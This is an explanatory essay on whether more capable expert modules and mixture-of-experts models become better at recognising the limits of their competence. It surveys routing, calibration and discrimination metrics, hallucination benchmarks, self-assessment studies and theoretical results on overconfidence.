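# Do expert AI models get better at knowing their limits as they become more capable?

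## Expert modules, the limits of their competence, and how errors there are counted

In many AI systems, a component called a router sends each input to one of several expert modules. These are models, or parts of a model, that each handle one kind of input, such as computer code or medical questions. This arrangement saves computation and lets developers improve one field without touching the others. It can also cause errors when an input uses the vocabulary of an expert's field but requires knowledge from another. The expert may then give a fluent, confident answer that is wrong.

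In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Forest Mars (2026) called whether that failure fades or grows as expert modules improve the most critical open question. Drawing on psychology, Mars argues that human experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble their own field but work differently underneath, because the resemblance removes the doubt that keeps novices careful. Mars's main example is the physicists and mathematicians who priced derivatives before the 2008 crash. Their equations carried over from physics well enough, but traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour in response to a physicist's model.

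The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Mars leans towards the view that scale makes the problem worse, but states the question as a conditional. The problem is temporary if more capable experts also get better at estimating their own uncertainty, and becomes more severe if they grow more confident without getting better at recognising their limits. Mars adds that the outcome depends on whether training rewards only good work inside the expert's field or also penalises confident answers outside it.

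An expert model's competence boundary is the limit beyond which its answers stop being reliable. A boundary error is a wrong answer that the expert gives, without warning, to an input beyond that limit. For an expert on computer networks, a question about how much load a fishing net can bear is a near-domain input because it shares words with the field but needs different knowledge. A request for a sonnet is a far-domain input because it is unlike anything in the field. Capability here means accuracy on tasks within the field. It is distinct from parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and the amount of computing used in training, though it tends to rise with both.

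### What people mean by an expert

"Expert" can mean a subnetwork inside a model, a whole model behind a router, or a general model used for specialist work. Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

The subnetworks belong to a design called mixture of experts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary layer every token goes through the same block of computation. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks side by side, and its router picks a few of them for each token. As Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set it out, the router gives each expert i a score hᵢ(x) for the token x and turns the scores into weights:

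gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x))

The weights add up to one. The router keeps the k experts with the largest weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains a model that uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token.

The evidence mostly suggests that these subnetworks do not divide work by field, with one handling biology and another law. Wang and colleagues found that experts in a standard model specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to label hundreds of experts and describes them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 internal features that best predicted when a given expert would run and sorted them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would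 have all 20 in one group. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the average was 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for random sorting. This suggests that an expert's work has some theme but covers a lot of unrelated material.

These studies disagree on how coherent a single expert's job is, but none of them found a subnetwork in standard models that specializes in a subject. This complicates Mars's argument, which treats the mixture-of-experts layer as the purest case of the problem. The argument requires an expert to have a field whose limits it can overstep, and a subnetwork that closes brackets has no such field.

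Developers can, however, build these models so that experts do line up with subjects. Wang and colleagues routed all the tokens in a document to experts from one shared pool during training, and groups of experts for mathematics, code and other subjects emerged. They could then keep only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject and lose about 1 percentage point of accuracy, compared with 10 for a standard model. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety separately, joined them into one model, and trained the router last. The mathematics expert raised the starting model's mathematics score from 23.6 to 55.8, but it scored 19.8 on tool use, below the starting model's 25.3. Scores like these show where an expert's competence ends, but not whether the expert gives any warning when it reaches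 that limit.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a similar design, in which each expert has its own row of numbers in the router. Developers compute the row from that expert's data alone, and they can add or remove an expert by adding or removing its row. However, this means that each row affects which inputs its expert receives without having been adjusted for the other experts. The design corrects for this with a negative bias that makes every expert a little harder to select.

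The more familiar arrangement is a router that chooses among whole models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and what the user asked for. Microsoft's *model-router* picks a language model for each prompt by weighing complexity, cost and performance. These routers sort inputs largely by difficulty, so their errors often send a question to a weaker model and only sometimes to the wrong specialist. Mars also counts systems that choose among software tools or document collections, each of which has a narrower and more clearly defined area of competence.

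General models are also used for specialist work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had practising American physicians compare answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system wrote them. The physicians rated a specialised clinical tool above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, but an earlier study had found general models ahead on several of the qualities it rated. Whichever result holds up, general models are serious competitors for this work. Most of the evidence on how well models recognise their limits comes from general models and image classifiers, because direct tests of expert modules at several sizes are rare. Applying findings from general models to expert modules assumes that narrowing a model to one field leaves its recognition of its own limits intact.

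### How an input reaches an expert that cannot handle it

An error occurs either because the router chose the wrong expert or because there was no right expert to choose. Mars separates these cases because the first calls for better recognition of boundaries and the second for a way to decline.

Mars illustrates a wrong choice of expert with the question "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" The question could be about a fishing net, but three of its words are common in computer networking. A router that works by similarity may send it to the computing expert, which will answer about network traffic, even if a materials expert is available. *MetaMoE* (2026) describes the same problem with single tokens, which can look alike but belong to different fields. The risk is greater in that system because its router learns from stand-in data instead of the data the experts trained on.

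Mars illustrates the missing expert with a question about network effects in a market, put to a system that has experts on computer networks and graph theory but none on economics. The weights in a mixture-of-experts router cannot show that no expert fits, because they depend only on the differences between the experts' scores. Scores of 5.1, 5 and 5, which might mean that all three experts suit the token well, give weights of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. Scores of −4.9, −5 and −5, which might mean that all three suit it badly, give exactly the same weights. Any sign of a poor fit in the raw scores is therefore lost before the router chooses, and the top k experts run regardless.

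A router separate from the expert models can withhold a query from all of them, but it may do so less reliably as specialists are added. Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, built a router that compares each query with a short description of every specialist and measures how far the best match score exceeds the median. If the gap is too small, the query goes to a general service. They made specialists out of subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and mixed in 300 off-topic queries, half of them about banking. They first set the minimum gap for a system of three specialists, then kept it fixed as they added more. At 14 specialists, between 34% and 68% of the off-topic queries got through to a specialist, depending on the matching model, probably because a longer list of descriptions is more likely to include one that resembles an off-topic query by chance.

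The remedy was to let the minimum gap grow with the number of specialists K:

T(K) = c₀ + c₁ ln K

Srun and colleagues fitted the two constants for each matching model on off-topic queries alone. With 14 specialists, this raised the share of off-topic queries rejected by 28 to 40 percentage points. It also raised the share of queries wrongly rejected, among those that belonged with a specialist, by 1 to 5 points.

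The router's overall accuracy showed little of this failure. The fixed gap scored only about 2 to 5 points worse than the growing one, because 1,400 of the 1,700 test queries belonged to some specialist. So they report two further figures. Specialist recall is the share of in-field queries that reach the right specialist, and a low value points to wrong choices or needless caution. General recall is the share of off-topic queries that reach the general service, and a low value points to queries that went to a specialist when none was suitable.

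Their off-topic queries were also easy to spot, because a question about a bank card looks nothing like one about abstract algebra. When the specialists covered nine overlapping branches of medicine, the matching models sent only 36% to 66% of the medical questions to the right branch, while the best router built on a language model sent 86% correctly. Some of those misses are harmless, since a medical question that falls back to the general service also counts as a miss.

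### Calibration is not the same as telling right from wrong

An expert that receives a misdirected input can avoid giving a wrong answer by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. To abstain at the right times, it needs some signal of confidence. Researchers can grade that signal in two ways, which people often confuse.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) sets out the procedure, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in it that were right, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

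ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts a pair with equal confidence as half.

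Suppose an expert receives 1,000 inputs, 900 from its own field and 100 near-domain ones, and reports 90% confidence every time. It gets 873 of the in-field inputs and 27 of the near-domain ones right, for an overall accuracy of exactly 90%. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. Yet the expert is right on only 27% of the near-domain inputs, despite reporting 90% confidence. Its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Making the expert decline below a confidence threshold wouldn't help, because it would answer everything at any threshold up to 90% and nothing at a higher one.

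*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the general form of this case, with zero calibration error and chance discrimination, as a warning against relying on ECE alone. Milder versions occur in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared two ways of training models to report confidence. Both reached similarly low ECE in most cases, but when labelled examples were scarce, one had a worse AUROC, apparently because it had learned little more than the model's average accuracy. The same paper found that some correction methods lower ECE just by reducing confidence on every question alike, which doesn't help separate good answers from bad.

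A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of three answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, of which the first two are right. Both right answers rank above the wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the model had only 0.5 confidence in one of the right answers, and with each answer in its own bin the ECE is 0.23. This fault is less serious at a competence boundary than poor ranking, because an operator can still find a confidence cut-off that keeps the right answers and drops the wrong one.

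AUROC has a trap of its own for anyone who compares weak models with strong ones. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of how well language models monitor themselves, point out that AUROC mixes the quality of self-monitoring with plain skill at the task. A stronger model might therefore score higher without having become any better at judging itself. Psychologists have a correction for this in people, the M-ratio:

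M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

The quantity d′ measures how well someone performs a task, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. An M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) of 1 means that confidence uses all the information that went into the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. The choice of measure matters. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AUROC and M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. However, the M-ratio usually needs questions with a fixed set of possible answers, which rules out much of what people ask language models.

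### A thousand questions, three experts

All of this concerns confidence. One can also skip confidence and count what a model does when it lacks the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to language models, with the instruction to answer only if confident, and sorted the replies into four classes. Asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, a model that replies 24.8 is correct (c). A reply of 25 is partially correct (p), 28.0 is incorrect (i), and an admission of uncertainty counts as an abstention (a). From these come the accuracy and the hallucination rate:

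accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. Jackson and colleagues also compute an Omniscience Index, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), in which a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three experts are asked the same 1,000 questions, and none gives partial answers. A is a small model and B is a larger one. C is as large as B, but its developers used post-training, the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage, to make it decline when unsure.

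| | A (small) | B (larger) | C (larger, trained to decline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 700 | 600 |
| Wrong | 300 | 210 | 40 |
| Declined | 300 | 90 | 360 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 43% | 23% | 6% |
| Omniscience Index | 10 | 49 | 56 |

From A to B, the number of wrong answers falls from 300 to 210, and the wrong share of the answers given falls by almost half. But A declines half of the 600 questions it can't answer, while B declines only 90 of its 300, so the hallucination rate rises from 50% to 70%. That rate is plausible, since GPT-5 scored 81% in the benchmark's first results. People can therefore use correct figures from the same data to argue either that capability fixes boundary errors, citing the drop in wrong answers, or that it creates false confidence, citing the higher hallucination rate.

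Which model is better depends on the question. For a typical question from this set, B is better because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and it would stay ahead however heavily wrong answers were penalized. For a question beyond the model's knowledge, A is better because it declines half the time.

C gives fewer right answers than B, but it comes out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.59 of the credit for a right one. In medicine or law, a wrong answer surely deserves a larger penalty than that. C also shows the value of discrimination, a model's ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Suppose C differs from B only in when it declines to answer. Its 270 extra refusals then removed 170 wrong answers and 100 right ones. If the model's confidence had ranked its answers no better than chance, the same number of refusals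 would at best have removed about 62 wrong answers and 208 right ones.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

The harm that boundary errors do depends on how many of them survive every check. That number is a product of four things:

uncaught boundary errors = inputs × share beyond competence × share of those answered anyway × share of those nobody catches

Each share is taken from what remains after the previous factor, so the product equals the number of errors by definition, and the argument is about how each factor changes as experts improve. "Answered anyway" must mean answered wrongly. For the three experts, the second factor is one minus accuracy and the third is the hallucination rate, which gives 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300 errors for A, 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 210 for B and 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 40 for C. A flaw in this method is that it counts lucky guesses as competence.

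B beats A here only because its share of questions beyond competence is half as large. That difference is reasonable to assume when all the questions come from the expert's own field and the better model has learned more of it. It is much less reasonable for inputs that arrive through a router's mistake or a gap in the system's coverage, because getting better at computer networks teaches a model little about fishing nets. If 600 of the 1,000 inputs lay beyond both experts, and each kept answering such inputs at its old rate, B would make 420 errors and A would make 300.

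The last factor, the share of errors that escape notice, can also reverse the order. If A makes 300 errors and B makes 210, B leaves more uncaught when reviewers miss its errors at more than 1.43 times the rate they miss A's. For example, reviewers might miss half of A's errors, leaving 150, but three quarters of B's because its wrong answers read better, leaving about 158.

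## The view that more capable experts will recognise their limits

The hopeful answer to Mars's question is that boundary errors are temporary. The argument has four steps. First, judging whether one can answer a question is itself a prediction task, so a model should improve at it as it improves at other predictions. Second, more capable models form richer internal representations, which distinguish inputs that weaker models confuse. Third, training on text prediction rewards calibrated probabilities, so a model's confidence should indicate how likely it is to be right. Fourth, as an expert learns more, fewer inputs fall outside its competence.

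Nobody, including Mars, seems to have defended this whole argument as it applies to expert modules. Its steps come from people who studied general language models or made forecasts about them. Anyone who applies those steps to an expert behind a router must also assume that the expert can recognise its limits on inputs the router sends it by mistake.

### Self-assessment as a prediction task

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provided the founding evidence that self-assessment improves like other skills, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. They began with multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model gave to each lettered option as its confidence. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and the largest was very well calibrated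 on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks. However, models were not better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues used a measure called P(True). The model writes an answer, and the researchers then show it the question with that answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The method needs no extra training, but it does need a few worked examples in the prompt. Without them, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap widened as models grew. The researchers concluded that checking improves faster than answering, which is one of the most direct statements of the hopeful view in the research.

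Two of their other results are less encouraging. First, answers written by small models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers written by large ones. So as a model improves, its remaining mistakes get harder to spot, and it has to get better at checking just to keep up. Second, accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option in a question with "none of the above". Even with 20 worked examples, the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can apparently be good at weighing the options it has without being good at noticing that none of them fits, and an expert needs to notice this when a router has sent it the wrong input.

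### Self-assessment on unfamiliar tasks

P(True) rates an answer that already exists. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know", and had to train the model to make it. They sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia collection. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions and responded sensibly to context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. This rose to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

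The weak point is what happened on other kinds of task. These are the AUROC scores of the largest model after training on trivia alone, and after training on every task type listed except school mathematics:

| Task type | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all but school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
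| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Every score is above the chance level of 0.5, and on arithmetic, story completion and Python, the scores of models trained on trivia generally rose with model size. Both results support the hopeful view. But scores on three of the four unfamiliar tasks were below 0.7, and calibration on them was often poor.

Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly everything. This is the safer error at the boundary of an expert's knowledge, since an expert that doubts itself on anything unfamiliar will decline too often but will rarely mislead anyone. But when training covered more task types, the model went from underconfident to overconfident on school mathematics problems, which it still had not trained on, even though it got better at ranking them.

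P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by comparing two models of equal size trained on different text. On trivia questions that only one of them could answer, each model's P(IK) was higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right, but only by 6 or 7 percentage points. The small margin matters for expert modules because a question about a fishing net may be easy for a materials expert and hopeless for a networking expert. A signal that mostly tracks general difficulty would miss the networking expert's error.

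A confidence score can perform well without assessing the model's answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that depended only on the difficulty of the question and ignored the answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost no calibration error. They also tested real models and, averaging over many ways of estimating confidence, found smaller gains with model size than earlier studies had.

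The table also includes no near-domain tasks. Arithmetic looks very different from trivia, which gives a model a visible cue that it is outside its familiar domain. Mars worries about inputs that lack such a cue.

### Richer representations

Larger models might pick up subtler cues. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, provide the evidence for this step. Inside a language model, each input becomes a long list of numbers, its representation. Barkley and colleagues took the representations of ordinary in-field inputs and computed their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations go together. They then scored each new input, with representation z, by its distance from the mean:

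S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A high score means the input is unusual, after allowing for normal variation. The method needs no labelled examples and does not change the model.

They applied it to CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant doesn't handle. AUROC here measures how well the score ranks those requests above the rest. It rose from 0.856 with a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters to 0.867 at 1.7 billion and 0.903 at 4 billion. Image models showed a similar trend. But on a second text benchmark, AUROC hardly changed (0.939, 0.934 and 0.951), perhaps because the smallest model already did well.

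This shows that the larger models contain better information about what is unfamiliar, but not that they use it, because a separate detector made the judgments without using the models' own confidence. That may not matter to someone building a system of experts. Barkley and colleagues suggest putting such a detector in front of a language model to screen requests, and a more elaborate version of theirs took only 5.4 milliseconds to judge a request before the 4-billion-parameter model wrote anything. The harder problem is that an expert may handle an unfamiliar request well and fail on one that looks normal.

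### Why text prediction can produce honest confidence

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the best account of why we should expect a model's confidence to be trustworthy. Researchers already knew that models trained only on text prediction tend to be calibrated about the next token, but this is of limited use when "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore studied calibration over meanings, which they call semantic calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

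Their explanation starts from how text prediction penalises errors. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on a certain set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If q is the probability on the favoured meaning, the part of the average loss that depends on q is:

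loss(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This loss is 0.696 at q = 0.7 and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at q = 0.6. The model could therefore lower its loss just by being less confident. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training makes the easy corrections, which is plausible but they have only partly proved it.

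The model writes one token at a time, so it can easily shift probability away from "Paris" only if it already has information, at the first token, about how likely it is to end up there. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted this spread accurately, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

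The condition explains when semantic calibration fails. In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. When the same models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On the easier problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of the sampled answers than that accuracy warranted.

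Post-training can also break calibration by replacing the text-prediction loss with a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained further on worked examples had both used the text-prediction loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of answers to favour the one rated better, was badly calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found similar damage and largely repaired it by flattening the model's probabilities with a single fixed adjustment, but they warned that heavier training might do damage that this adjustment couldn't undo.

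The most awkward finding for the hopeful view is that model size made no difference to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among models that had trained only on text prediction and answered directly, and models with under a billion parameters were already well calibrated. Their theory doesn't predict a correlation either. This removes a reason to expect progress, because if small expert models are already well calibrated, text prediction can't be what will make larger ones better calibrated.

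### Calibration inside a field and inputs outside it

However, good calibration within a field doesn't guarantee good calibration on inputs outside it. Nakkiran and colleagues limit their claim to inputs like those in the training data, and they don't expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. If one input in ten falls outside an expert's field, the expert can be far too confident on those inputs and still be perfectly calibrated on average.

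The best reply is that topics outside the expert's field may still have been in its training data. Developers usually build a specialist from a general model, which was trained on text about fishing nets as well as computer networks. If near-domain inputs made up a reasonable share of that text, training also pushed the model towards honest confidence on them. This reply has some force, but it depends on the later specialist training not undoing that effect, and it doesn't apply to an expert trained only on narrow data. It is also unclear whether self-assessment is a single skill that a model can transfer from one field to another, which Liu and colleagues treat as an open question.

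The objection is weaker against Barkley and colleagues' detector, which needs only a sample of in-field inputs and does not use calibration. The hopeful view lacks a test of such a detector, or of P(IK), on near-domain inputs to specialist models of several sizes.

### A boundary that moves outward

An expert could make fewer boundary errors by knowing more, without recognising its limits any better. Suzuki, a mathematician at the University of Hong Kong, comes closest to defending this idea in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suzuki accepts that language models can't avoid hallucination altogether but argues that this doesn't explain the problems people meet in practice, because the probability of hallucination can become negligible. Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, claims more loosely that hallucinations become rarer as models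 get bigger.

Any such probability depends on which inputs arrive, and the inputs a router sends by mistake come from outside the field in which the expert has improved. The step works best when an expert improves because its underlying general model has improved, since its knowledge then grows in every field. It works worst when the expert improves through more specialist training. For example, the mathematics expert that Morrison and colleagues trained got better at mathematics but worse at tool use.

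### Forecasts that hallucination would end

Several prominent optimists have predicted when the problem would be solved or start to improve. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of the field, offered to bet $25,000 against this, then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz, who runs a company that rates news sources, expected models to begin to stop making things up in 2024. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus also recalls that the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman predicted in 2023 that the problem would be solved within three months, but declined a bet of $100,000.

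These dates have passed, and hallucination has not ended. In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wrote in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it persisted even in state-of-the-art systems, and two months later GPT-5 had a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Suleyman's forecast is harder to score than Hoffman's because its 20% allowance means little unless the questions are specified. A model could easily meet it on simple questions and miss it on hard ones. Suleyman later sounded more cautious about a related problem. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI*, he thought that consistent results would take two more generations of models and up to 100 times more computing power.

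Two months after Suleyman's prediction, O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, reported the pessimists' view that hallucination might never end. Their view has held up better than his so far. But his missed deadline is weak evidence against a trend, and it is too early to know whether hallucination will ever end.

In April 2024, Raza Habib, who founded the AI company Humanloop, said that hallucinations would be solvable within a year (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). He argued that models are surprisingly well calibrated before developers train them on human preferences, and that this training undoes the calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues later found much the same pattern. Habib was wrong about the timing, but he may well have been right about the cause. If so, developers need to change how they carry out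 the last stages of training, rather than simply wait for more capable models.

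## The view that more capable experts will be more confidently wrong

The pessimistic answer comes from the paper that posed the question. In its conclusion, Mars states that scaling won't solve the problem and that more capable experts will make it worse. The argument has four steps, which can be illustrated with the question about how a net handles sudden increases in load.

First, the question triggers the computing expert because its vocabulary resembles that of computing. Second, the expert answers fluently, because the material is familiar once it treats the net as a set of connected machines and the load as traffic. Third, nothing signals the mismatch. The answer has the right terminology and a sensible structure because it would be a good answer to a different question. Fourth, greater skill makes the wrong answer more convincing, so Mars expects an expert with a real grasp of computing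 to be more confidently wrong about fishing nets than a superficial model.

On this account, thinking harder doesn't help. Human experts who stop to reflect use the tools of their own field, so they build a better case for the wrong conclusion. If the same is true of models that reason step by step before answering, longer reasoning would only strengthen the argument for a boundary error. Mars also suspects that a single general model can make this mistake internally, without a router, which is one reason to look at evidence from general models.

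### Gaps in the argument

Mars has reported no experiment, though one is in preparation, so the four steps rest on reasoning and other people's research. Some of that research doesn't closely match the claims it is cited for. Mars cites a 1999 paper by Hinds, *The curse of expertise*, for the claim that experts can't feel the difference between real recognition and a superficial match, but Hinds studied how well experts predict the performance of novices.

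Another reference seems to be mistaken. Mars cites a 2023 paper by Allingham and colleagues, *Sparse MoEs meet Out-of-Distribution Detection*, to argue that calibration can't expose these errors in mixture-of-experts models. They did publish a paper with a similar title, *Sparse MoEs Meet Efficient Ensembles*, but its results are more encouraging. They combined mixtures of experts with ensembles (groups of models that make predictions jointly) and got better uncertainty estimates from image models with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

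Some direct evidence also counts against this view. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a two-expert model that labels the parts of an image. On images unlike its training data, its uncertainty estimates were more reliable than an ensemble's. So a mixture of experts can give a usable warning, at least when the system compares its experts' predictions. But the study didn't vary the experts' capability, so it doesn't test the fourth step.

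The second step has a conceptual problem, because it treats fluency as confidence. Mars counts low perplexity as a mark of high confidence. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, given the probability p that the model assigned to each of its n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. But a model can assign high probability to each token in an answer about network traffic and still be uncertain whether the question was about traffic. Suppose it answers the net question 50 times, and 30 answers are about computers and 20 about fishing. Each answer may have low perplexity, yet the model's confidence over meanings, as Nakkiran and colleagues measure it, is only 60%. An expert that gave 50 answers about computers would have a confidence of 100%. Experiments are needed to find out which of these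 happens and whether it changes as experts improve.

The example also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Without context, the net question is ambiguous, and a careful person might also assume it was about computers. If the question mentioned a trawler, a more capable expert would probably use that clue better. The argument needs cases where the clue is there and the more capable expert still misses it.

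### What a training loss leaves open

A more general argument supports part of the pessimistic view without relying on psychology. Training adjusts an expert f to reduce its average loss on examples drawn from some distribution P:

L(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss on one example. Changing the expert's confidence on inputs that never occur under P does not change the loss. However low it gets, the loss therefore cannot distinguish between two experts that behave identically throughout their field, even if one reports 30% confidence outside it and the other reports 99%.

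In practice, near-domain inputs are usually rare in the training data rather than absent. If they make up a share ε of the data, overconfidence on them raises the overall loss by ε times the average extra penalty. The expert in the earlier example is right on 27% of near-domain inputs but reports 90% confidence. Under the logarithmic loss used in text prediction, its average penalty on those inputs is 1.71, and reporting 27% confidence would reduce it to 0.58. If one training example in 10,000 is of this kind, correcting the overconfidence would lower the average loss by only about 0.0001, so training provides very little incentive to correct it.

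This is a strong argument against relying on capability to fix the problem, but a much weaker argument that capability makes it worse. It applies equally to weak and strong experts, and it allows for underconfidence as easily as overconfidence. Predicting overconfidence requires a reason to think that networks extend their confidence to inputs they haven't learned about. Similarity may be such a reason, since what an expert learned from questions about traffic will tend to carry over to questions that look like them.

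### Confidence far from the training data

Some of the best-known evidence that better networks can be worse calibrated comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Guo and colleagues found that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer classification errors, and that greater capacity was one of the factors affecting calibration. But they also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked very well. It divides all of a network's scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the network less confident without changing its answers.

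That correction can't work everywhere, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Take an input x and move outwards along a ray, to 2x, 10x, 1,000x and so on. Beyond some point the ray stays in a single region for good, where the score for class k is:

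fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

Because vₖ and aₖ are fixed within the region, the gap between the top two scores grows linearly with α, the distance along the ray. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, because if it halves the gap, going about twice as far along the ray restores it.

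The theorem doesn't hold for all classifiers. In a radial basis function network, each training example affects the class scores less the farther it is from the input. When an input is far from all the examples, every class scores about the same, so with ten classes the confidence falls to about 10%.

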